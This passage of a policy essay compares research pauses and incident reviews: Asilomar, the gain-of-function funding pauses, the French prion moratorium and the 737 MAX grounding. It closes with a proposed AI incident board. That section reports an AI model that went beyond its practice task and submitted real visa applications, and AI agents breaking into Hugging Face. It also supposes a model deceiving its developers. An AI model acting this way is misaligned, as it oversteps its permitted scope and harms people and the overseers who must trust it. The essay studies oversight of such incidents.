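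On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how people harmed by the research might sue. Grace reports that the talk scared the scientists and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and in the morning the scientists approved it by a show of hands. According to Fredrickson, only four or five voted against it, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter. The following day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

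Nobody had shown by then that the work was safe. But under the letter's terms, the work could resume once its hazards were either better evaluated or could be contained, and the scientists chose containment. The pause was short largely because they could agree on laboratory precautions in months, while finding out how dangerous the organisms were took years.

### From a ban to graded containment

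The new rules were based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, which combined physical barriers with limits on the organisms researchers could use.

| Risk | Main physical precautions | Organisms that carry the new DNA |
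|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing strains |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Existing strains until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
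| High | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

The weakened strains mattered because physical barriers can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a bacterium has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping and a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving outside. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. Berg and colleagues thought that such strains could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Grace notes that the strains were hardier than scientists believed, so the real gain was smaller.

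Researchers could use minimal containment when joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. Experiments linking animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA, which the moratorium had stopped, could go ahead under moderate containment with weakened strains. Researchers still could not clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful.

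The NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976 (NIH 1976). They applied from that day to the NIH's own laboratories and to everyone working under an NIH grant or contract. Other federal agencies adopted them too, and most companies complied, though no law required them to.

### How the rules loosened

The scientists at Asilomar expected the rules to be strictest at first and to change as evidence came in. But Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, says in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months. The NIH had included no procedure for revising them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while officials held hearings and answered objections.

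The main evidence concerned K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that researchers used in about 80% of studies. In June 1977, scientists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of turning it into an epidemic pathogen. Ordinary experiments also continued without harmful effects. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, lists most of the changes that followed.

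| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | The NIH exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and added a procedure for further revision |
| January 1980 | It lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments, and many researchers now had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | It lowered containment for work with additional host organisms |
| July 1981 | It exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
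| April 1982 | It kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, after rejecting a proposal to make them voluntary |

Once the NIH had a procedure for revision, it made four more changes in little over three years. Opponents of the research nearly stopped it from learning more about the risk. In May 1977 they sued to block an experiment designed to measure that risk, and it took until March 1978 for a court to refuse. If they had won, the NIH would have had less evidence for relaxing the rules, and the opponents would have been less likely to find out whether they were right.

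### Who paid for the caution

The moratorium delayed two types of experiment for seven months and mostly affected the researchers who had agreed to it. The guidelines were a heavier burden. Some experiments needed high-containment laboratories, which were scarce, and scientists had to persuade their universities to build new ones. Scientists also needed NIH approval before changing a project already under way, which Fredrickson says particularly irked them. The dispute took up a third to a half of Fredrickson's working hours between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

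Researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also faced local rules. The city council held angry hearings about work at the local universities, imposed its own temporary ban, and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. The board inspected laboratories and reviewed the containment planned for each experiment. Fredrickson places the hearings before September 1976, but the National Library of Medicine dates them to the summer of 1977. In either case, the council acted after scientists had ended their moratorium, which suggests that the scientists' decision had not resolved residents' concerns.

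Patients may also have lost something, but it is hard to say how much. Medicines made with recombinant DNA arrived later than scientists had predicted in 1975. Berg and Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, attribute the delay to unexpected difficulties in putting genes to use. They had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. The number of products began to rise steadily only in the mid-1980s, several years after the NIH had exempted most of the work.

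### Public trust or a false alarm?

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) argues that scientists won the public's trust because they raised the danger themselves, even though this hindered their own work, and let journalists watch them argue about it. Congress considered twelve bills to regulate the research but passed none, which left the NIH free to relax its rules as new evidence emerged. Laboratories also became safer in general. Before the controversy, many molecular biologists had little training in handling microbes, and some worked with viruses on open benches.

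The claim about trust is only partly convincing, because the moratorium also alerted people who then tried to stop the research altogether. Fredrickson thinks the scientists were right to pause but that their decision led to a "dangerous overreaction". Trust was also not the only reason the bills failed. Grace reports Berg's view that people lost interest in a ban once the research looked commercially valuable.

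The sceptics were right about the danger, as Berg concedes. He writes that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments by 2004 without any documented hazard to public health. Some signatories turned against the process much earlier. Watson came to oppose any regulation of the work, Boyer called the Asilomar conference "a nightmare", and Cohen compared events to a witch hunt. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg declined to answer when an interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out.

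The 1974 moratorium was justified under the break-even rule, even though the danger proved unreal, because a short halt to two types of experiment lost so little that even a small chance of harm outweighed it. Review after an incident would have prevented little of the harm, since nobody can recall a new pathogen once it has spread. The case against the strict rules of 1976 to 1979 is stronger. Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and Fredrickson regrets that the people who wrote the guidelines did not consult more experts on infection. With their advice and a procedure for revision, the NIH might have relaxed the rules about two years sooner.

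It is also uncertain how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and safety rules that halve the rate. The rules halve the problem if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape is catastrophic, they only delay the catastrophe by about a month.

### Why it held, and whether AI is similar

Biologists paused dangerous virus research in 2012, and in 2023 people who wanted a pause in AI training cited the 1974 moratorium as a precedent. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on why scientists complied with the moratorium.

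The field was small enough for most of its leaders to meet in one room. Companies had almost nothing at stake, because nobody had yet found a practical use for the technique. The moratorium was narrow, so researchers had plenty of other work, and they knew the planned meeting would soon reconsider it. Having a shared funder explains less than people often suppose, because scientists observed the moratorium before there was any penalty for breaking it. NIH money later gave force to the guidelines. Fear of outside regulation probably helped too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases of self-restraint that somewhat resemble AI, and lists a small field and the threat of government action among the conditions that seem to make self-restraint more likely.

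All these conditions were present at once, so one case can't show which of them were essential. AI research has some of them.

| Condition in 1974 | Frontier AI research |
|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Partly: few companies train frontier models, but many people can modify open-weight ones |
| A shared funder | No: the companies raise money from different investors and customers |
| Little commercial pressure | No: they compete to sell the models |
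| A narrow target | Possible, but the same training often improves both useful and dangerous abilities |
| A set date for review | Possible: whoever proposes a pause can include one |

Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk, whereas leading biologists had organised the moratorium. That difference has narrowed, as Yoshua Bengio and other well-known AI researchers now warn of the dangers.

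People designing an AI pause can choose a narrow target and set a date for review, but they can't give AI companies a shared funder or stop them from competing for customers. A government would probably have to supply the pressure to pause that these companies lack.

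## The pauses in dangerous virus research, 2012 to 2017

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. The disputed experiments could make a virus or other microbe more dangerous to people. Flu researchers voluntarily paused one kind of this work in 2012, much as molecular biologists had paused some of their own research in 1974. The US government withheld funding from a wider range of gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, and from a still wider range in 2025. The table also includes a French pause, which began only after laboratory workers had fallen ill.

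| Pause | What set it off | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Two studies in which the virus came to spread between ferrets | 60 days | About a year |
| US funding, 2014 | Accidents in government laboratories | Until a new policy | 38 months |
| French prion research, 2021 | A second laboratory worker's diagnosis | Three months | About 14 months at one institute, longer at others |
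| US funding, 2025 | A presidential order | Until a new policy is in operation | 17 months by mid-November 2026, and still going |

Both of the pauses that began with an end date lasted more than four times as long as planned.

### The voluntary pause on H5N1

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work answered an important question by showing that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape or that someone would misuse the published results.

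In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop work on transmissible H5N1 for 60 days. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they kept to the halt until January 2013 to allow time for discussion. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that the studies helped with monitoring H5N1 in the wild but that the subject needed a broader international debate. In February 2013 the US government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens.

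The pause delayed follow-up work, but both groups had already done the experiments that caused the alarm. The pause also produced no new evidence about how likely an escape was. The argument resumed in May 2013, when a Chinese group published another study, done before the pause, of how H5N1 might spread between mammals. A former president of the Royal Society was among those who condemned it.

### Accidents in government laboratories

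In 2014, US government laboratories reported three safety failures in quick succession. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Government scientists found six vials of smallpox virus, left over from the 1950s, in a poorly labelled box. The CDC sent another laboratory a sample of a bird flu virus without realising that it contained H5N1.

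None of the three accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment. The US Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes them as unrelated to the H5N1 studies. But they showed that well-equipped laboratories could lose track of dangerous microbes. The NIH said in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that the accidents had led the government to reassess the balance of risk and benefit.

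In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, formed by the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and colleagues, called for a halt to work on potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks. More than 300 people eventually signed its statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was essential to understanding disease and that scientists could do it safely, and over 200 people signed that statement. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, signed both.

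### What the government stopped

The U.S. government (2014) announced its pause on 17 October 2014. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), agencies would withhold funding for studies that made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through respiratory droplets. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Withholding funds could not stop privately funded work, so the government asked everyone doing such research to pause voluntarily. Newsday reported that studies of naturally occurring strains could continue unless researchers could reasonably expect them to make a virus more dangerous.

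The NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Soon after a public symposium that December, the government exempted seven of the 18 projects, which left eleven stopped. The pause affected only a small part of virology, but Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. Lipsitch called the announcement "really excellent news".

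Officials also had to decide which projects the pause covered. One NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China modified a bat coronavirus, and the NIH reportedly concluded that the pause did not apply to it. Some critics have since argued that it should have. According to the Congressional Research Service, others point out that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change had not made it more transmissible. When a pause covers experiments based on their expected results, someone has to predict those results, and the people best able to do so are often those who want to do the experiment.

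### What the risk assessment could measure

The government's stated purpose was to assess the risks and benefits and then write a new policy. The NIH commissioned the assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which completed it in 2016. The firm could estimate how much worse an accident would be with a modified virus than with a natural one, but it could not reliably estimate how often such accidents happen. It described the benefits without quantifying them.

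An invented example shows why the missing accident rate matters. Suppose ten laboratories work on a modified virus for ten years, one escape in ten starts a pandemic, and a pandemic kills ten million people. If each laboratory lets the virus escape once in every 1,000 years of work, the expected number of deaths is about 100,000. If the rate is once in every 100,000 years, the expected number is about 1,000. Someone who knows only that the modified virus is five times as dangerous as the natural one can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

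Data on laboratory accidents are poor because nobody collects them all. The Congressional Research Service explains that laboratories must report some accidents to the NIH or other agencies, depending on the microbe and who pays for the work, while other accidents never become known outside the institution. Some researchers doubt that any assessment could settle whether the risks outweigh the benefits, because the data are poor, the possible accidents and benefits lie in the future, and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others reply that experts in many fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

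A national record of accidents would have reduced this uncertainty without any dangerous experiments, and the pause was a good time to start keeping this record. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the agency that audits for Congress, notes that GAO had earlier recommended that one federal body be responsible for evaluating the combined risk from high-containment laboratories. The government had not done this by December 2025, eleven years after the pause began.

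The process did help narrow the dispute. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small subset of experiments that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The board implied that most gain-of-function research needed no extra federal review.

### The review that replaced the pause

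In January 2017 the White House published guidance on how agencies should review the riskiest projects before funding them. HHS adopted a review process that December, and the pause ended. Under it, a department-level group considered the risks and likely benefits of a proposed experiment, and whether the researchers could carry it out safely.

So the work could restart once a review was in place, and nobody had to show that it had become less dangerous. The scientists at Asilomar had made a similar choice, but they agreed on safety rules within seven months. The American officials took more than five times as long, including almost a year after the White House guidance was ready.

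The review also had gaps. HHS was the only agency to set up such a review, and the review did not apply to privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that companies do about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. People also continued to disagree about which experiments the review covered. In 2022, for example, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two Covid-19 variants. Critics said the experiment should have gone through the extra review, but the researchers denied that it was gain-of-function research.

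### Was the pause worth it?

Researchers who opposed the pause argued that it stopped work meant to prevent pandemics. Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccines against them lose their effect. If scientists know beforehand which mutations make a virus more dangerous, they can look for those mutations in samples from birds and people, and health authorities can decide which vaccines to prepare and stockpile. Paul Duprex, a virologist who helped found Scientists for Science, said the accidents of 2014 were exceptions to a good safety record. He thought the government should have improved its laboratories instead of stopping useful experiments.

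The Cambridge Working Group considered the accidents sufficient evidence for a halt, since even secure laboratories had made serious mistakes. This is a good argument about one part of the risk, because the accidents showed that containment can fail, which anyone who dismissed the danger had to deny. It was still unclear from the accidents how often containment fails, how a modified virus would behave in people, and how valuable the experiments were.

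Later evidence on the benefits only partly supports the objectors. GAO found that gain-of-function research of concern has improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but found no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. It did find broad consensus that the research can be dangerous. GAO relied on 18 publications, seven of them commentaries, and on interviews with eight experts, so its findings are closer to a survey of opinion than a measurement. They make it hard to argue that the pause delayed a particular vaccine or to rule that out.

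Starting the pause was reasonable under the break-even rule because it stopped eleven projects, left most flu and coronavirus research alone, and addressed a harm that no later review could undo. Its length is harder to defend, because those eleven projects lost time for 38 months while the accident rate, the most useful number for settling the argument, remained unknown.

### The 2025 order and the ban that followed

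The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute. In December 2024 the majority on a US House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably emerged from a laboratory or research accident. The minority said that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained plausible. The evidence so far has not settled the question, but if the pandemic did start in a laboratory, the warnings of 2014 were far more urgent than most people believed.

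In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The NIH announced in *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work. According to a summary by the University of Maine, in June the NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, suspended all the others until a new policy took effect, and told every grant holder to check for work that might qualify. The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus, but this one applied to any infectious agent or toxin that research could make more harmful or more transmissible.

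The new policy took more than 14 months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, divides the work into two groups:

- Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious.
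- They may fund research that merely has the potential for such an outcome, but only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it falls outside the ban.

This is a much bigger change than the one in 2017, which let officials approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risk. Now they have to refuse it, although they should consider medical benefits when deciding whether the policy covers an experiment. For part of the field, a temporary suspension has become a ban with no end date. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

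The policy also requires scientists to pause an individual funded experiment as soon as they find that it may meet the definition of dangerous research, and to report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to do so can lose federal funding for up to five years. The penalty is needed because scientists who report honestly may lose their projects. To catch scientists who don't report honestly, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk.

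Reactions to the policy are mixed, even among people who have supported regulation. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised this research, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because it forbids experiments like the H5N1 studies of 2011. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warns that it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Lipsitch, who had wanted the 2014 pause, is less enthusiastic this time. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes him as saying that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

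His worry about vagueness is serious, because the ban's scope depends largely on what officials consider a "substantial risk" or a serious consequence for society. A university that could lose its funding for five years has good reason to drop any project that might fall under the ban, including harmless ones. The ban could then stop much more research than was intended, and nobody would count the experiments that scientists never proposed.

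The suspension was still in force in mid-November 2026. The NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspension would end once agencies had published their guidance and the review body existed. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for guidance to research institutions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the flagged projects as paused and told researchers to wait for the guidance.

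### The French prion moratorium

French laboratories stopped work on prions in 2021, after a laboratory worker had died. Prions are misshapen proteins that cause fatal brain diseases. In May 2010 Émilie Jaumain, who worked at France's national agricultural research institute, pricked her thumb while cleaning equipment used to store the brains of laboratory mice. She developed symptoms of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, in 2017 and died of it in 2019.

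The first response was a review by government inspectors, who found in 2020 that French prion laboratories complied with the safety rules but could do better. They counted at least 17 accidents in ten years, five involving cuts from contaminated blades. Several laboratories introduced safer tools, such as plastic scalpels, and the research continued. Then in July 2021 a retired laboratory worker was found to have Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, and five public research institutions suspended their prion work for three months.

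The evidence was one death with a plausible cause in the laboratory and a second case that might have the same cause, so nobody needed to estimate a probability from theory, as the Americans had tried to do. Waiting for that evidence was less reckless than it would have been with a pandemic virus, because a laboratory accident with prions mainly endangers the person who has the accident. Waiting still did serious harm to the workers, and the 2020 review came too late for both of them.

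The agricultural institute restarted its prion research in September 2022, while other institutes kept theirs suspended. Jaumain's symptoms took about seven years to appear. If someone had a similar accident in the month after the restart, the first symptoms might not appear until about 2030, so a lack of new cases cannot yet show that the safer tools have worked.

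## The Boeing 737 MAX: review after one crash and grounding after two

A prion laboratory may wait seven years to find out that a safety measure has failed. Airlines usually find out much sooner, because they repeat nearly the same operation millions of times a year and record what happens. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 2018 and 2022 had one chance in 13.7 million of dying. The chance was one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, about 39 times as high. Better engines, navigation and training all helped, and accident investigations prompted many of the changes.

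Aviation is the strongest example of learning from accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case for that claim, because investigators traced the fault within days of the first crash, yet the regulator let the aircraft keep flying until the second.

### How accident investigation works

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the rules and certifies aircraft. The separation matters because the FAA's own mistakes may be among the causes of an accident.

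Under international rules, investigators work to prevent accidents and leave blame to the courts, which makes pilots and engineers more willing to talk. Flight recorders preserve evidence. The country where the aircraft crashed usually leads the inquiry, and the manufacturer's country takes part. The findings are public so that every airline can use them.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974, after a misunderstanding, a TWA jet hit a Virginia hillside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report such events confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for those who report an unintentional violation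 within ten days.

The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its advice. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) describes a very similar near miss in 2013 and a supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic at the airport, which the FAA denied. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations by March 2025, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, although the investigation didn't end until early 2026. Investigators can therefore prompt a change before they finish, if someone with authority is willing to make it.

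### The Lion Air crash

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a 737 MAX, the newest version of a jet from the 1960s. Boeing had given it larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which made the controls feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail.

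In a summary of its review, the FAA (2020) explains how the software failed:

1. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. A repair shop had miscalibrated the one on the Lion Air jet, so it wrongly showed a steep angle.
2. MCAS responded by pushing the nose down.
3. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS pushed again.
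4. After several pushes, they could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

The same jet had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The near miss was a chance to identify the danger without loss of life, but nobody understood it before the jet took off again.

Indonesian investigators recovered the flight data recorder and shared a preliminary analysis with the FAA on 4 November, six days after the crash. The FAA and Boeing recognised the repeated MCAS commands. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond, and then instructed Boeing to change the software. Up to this point, the review process had worked well.

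### The decision to keep flying

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives these figures for a fleet expected to number 4,800 aircraft. The estimate already allowed for the emergency directive. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

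The estimate of fifteen crashes was a weaker reason to ground the fleet than it may sound, because it covered three decades and far more aircraft than were then in service. Spread evenly, it comes to one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Some 400 jets flying for the seven months until July would add up to about 233 such years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2.4%.

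That low figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The table shows how the chance changes with the failure rate.

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Chance of another crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% |

Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault, and one had crashed. Two cases are a tiny sample, but if only one crew in 100 failed, a crash by the second known occurrence would be very unlikely. The FAA instead concluded from the flight that landed safely that an average crew with no warning could work out what was wrong.

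In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance was based on pilots reacting within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had probably never heard of it.

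The break-even rule gives a rough idea of when an early grounding would have been worthwhile. The eventual grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the Reuters story *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. At that rate, an early grounding of seven months would cost about $7 billion. A crash that killed 190 people would be a $1.9 billion loss at the $10 million per life that US policymakers use. It would probably also lead to the long grounding, bringing the total to about $22 billion. The early grounding therefore breaks even if the chance of a crash is about 32%, which corresponds to roughly one crew in six failing.

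So the decision to keep flying was defensible on the FAA's assumption, but not if crews were as likely to fail as the two Lion Air flights suggested. This calculation is crude because it leaves out airlines' losses and the possibility that an early grounding would overrun, which would have made grounding harder to justify. But it shows that the FAA most needed to know how likely crews were to fail. It could have measured this by testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator, at trivial cost compared with a grounding or a crash. It did use airline crews later, to check the repaired design.

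The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that the FAA had broadly followed its process. But according to HSToday's summary of the findings, the agency had not updated the underlying guidance for more than a decade and lacked quantified data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Its forecast therefore looked precise but relied on a number that nobody had measured.

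### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX jets since the Lion Air crash, bringing the fleet to 387. Within two days China, Australia, Britain and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. The FAA said on the evening of 12 March that its data provided "no basis to order grounding".

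According to AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), individual FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the jet because the two crashes looked similar. One engineer's preliminary estimate put the chance of another accident within 60 days at 25%. The December forecast implies a chance of about 0.7% for the same fleet and period. Officials chose to wait for more detailed data, and nobody completed or reviewed the engineer's estimate.

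FAA officials had some reason to hesitate. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that other data suggested the crashes did not involve the same system. They were also frustrated that foreign regulators had acted before anybody had data linking the two crashes.

On 13 March, two pieces of evidence linked the crashes: satellite tracking showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways, and a part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps were up, which MCAS requires to operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, the last major regulator to do so.

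The FAA waited three days for evidence that the crashes were connected before it stopped flights. No MAX crashed in that time, but two new aircraft of the same type had already crashed within five months, and it would have been more reasonable to stop flights until there was evidence that the crashes were not connected. A needless three-day grounding would have done little harm.

### What ended the grounding

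The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after what Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. It set specific restart conditions:

- MCAS now compares two sensors, and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never so far that pilots cannot control the aircraft with the column.
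- A separate monitor shuts down false stabilizer commands from the flight computers.
- Airlines had to install the changes and test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again.
- Pilots at US airlines had to complete special training.

The FAA also approved the design changes itself, though it often delegates that work to Boeing employees. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) adds that agency staff would inspect each newly built aircraft in person.

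The long grounding uncovered problems that had played no known part in the crashes. Wires ran too close together in about 12 places, and a very rare computer failure could have required pilots to react quickly. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told a pilots' union that the MCAS fixes might take "maybe six weeks-ish". Fixes made that quickly would probably have missed both problems.

The FAA let flights resume while the Ethiopian inquiry was still open. But each condition it set addressed a fault that engineers had identified, and they could test whether the repair worked. The officials who ended the 2014 pause on virus research had only set up a procedure for reviewing the research, so the 737 MAX's return to service is much better evidence that the danger had fallen.

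### When learning from accidents works

People in aviation learn quickly partly because they have many small failures to study. The NTSB has reported leading or supporting more than 1,000 domestic investigations at once, across all kinds of transport. Most minor events share a mechanism with some possible disaster, as the Lion Air jet's second-to-last flight did with its crash. But studying them helps only if people pass the information on and act on it. The near miss over Washington in 2013 did not prevent the fatal collision there in 2025.

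Investigators also need to be able to trace causes. Engineers could trace the MAX's fault from a miscalibrated sensor, through the software, to the movement of the tail. They could then make repairs at each step, and because the jets shared a design, the same repairs worked for the whole fleet.

The loss from the first accident also has to be limited. If the FAA's forecast was right and the Ethiopian crash was the first of 15, the repairs prevented the other 14, so r in the break-even rule (the share of the loss that review saves) was about 93%. The two crashes killed 346 people, but a share that high explains why review can be a sensible policy even when it starts with a disaster. If the first accident causes the whole loss, r is zero.

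Finally, someone must have the power to stop operations while the cause is unknown, and be prepared to use it. The FAA already had that power. After the second crash, one engineer's draft estimate put the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed, but the estimate did not lead to a grounding. The inspector general has since recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions. Regulators could also decide in advance how high the risk must be before flights stop, so that officials do not have to settle the question under pressure from a manufacturer.

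An outside investigator is useful here because agencies dislike examining their own errors. A National Academies panel later proposed 13 improvements to the FAA's method of assessing risk, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX assessment with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### An accident board for AI

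Senator Ed Markey has proposed an AI counterpart to the NTSB. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. AI companies now largely investigate themselves, which critics quoted in SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* see as a conflict of interest.

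The board would have plenty of small failures to study. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode itself, and the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

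GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules do not ensure that incidents are reported or independently investigated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the investigation was voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions. A board with subpoena power could investigate more fully. Anonymous reporting would probably work less well than in aviation, because so few companies build frontier models that the details of an incident might identify the developer.

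Turning findings into lasting repairs would be harder. Developers can log an agent's actions much as a flight recorder logs a flight, but the logs often don't show why the model acted as it did, and the company may replace that model within months. The board's most durable findings would probably concern the equipment and rules around a model, such as sandboxes, passwords and monitoring, since companies reuse these from one model to the next.

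The bill also covers only major cyber incidents, particularly those that affect federal civilian systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses of that kind. It might not cover a model that deceived its developers without breaking into anything. No accident board can replace precautions against irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic.

The bill's largest gap is that it gives no agency the power to suspend an AI model. The proposed board would be non-regulatory, like the NTSB, which helps keep it independent, but the NTSB works alongside the FAA, which can ground aircraft. After a serious AI incident, the developer would often decide whether to keep running the model, with the same commercial reasons to continue that Boeing had. Congress could give an agency the power to suspend a model at the board's request. The suspension should last until the developer has repaired the fault,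 not just until someone has found it, because the FAA knew within about a week what had gone wrong on the Lion Air flight and still let the 737 MAX fly for four more months.

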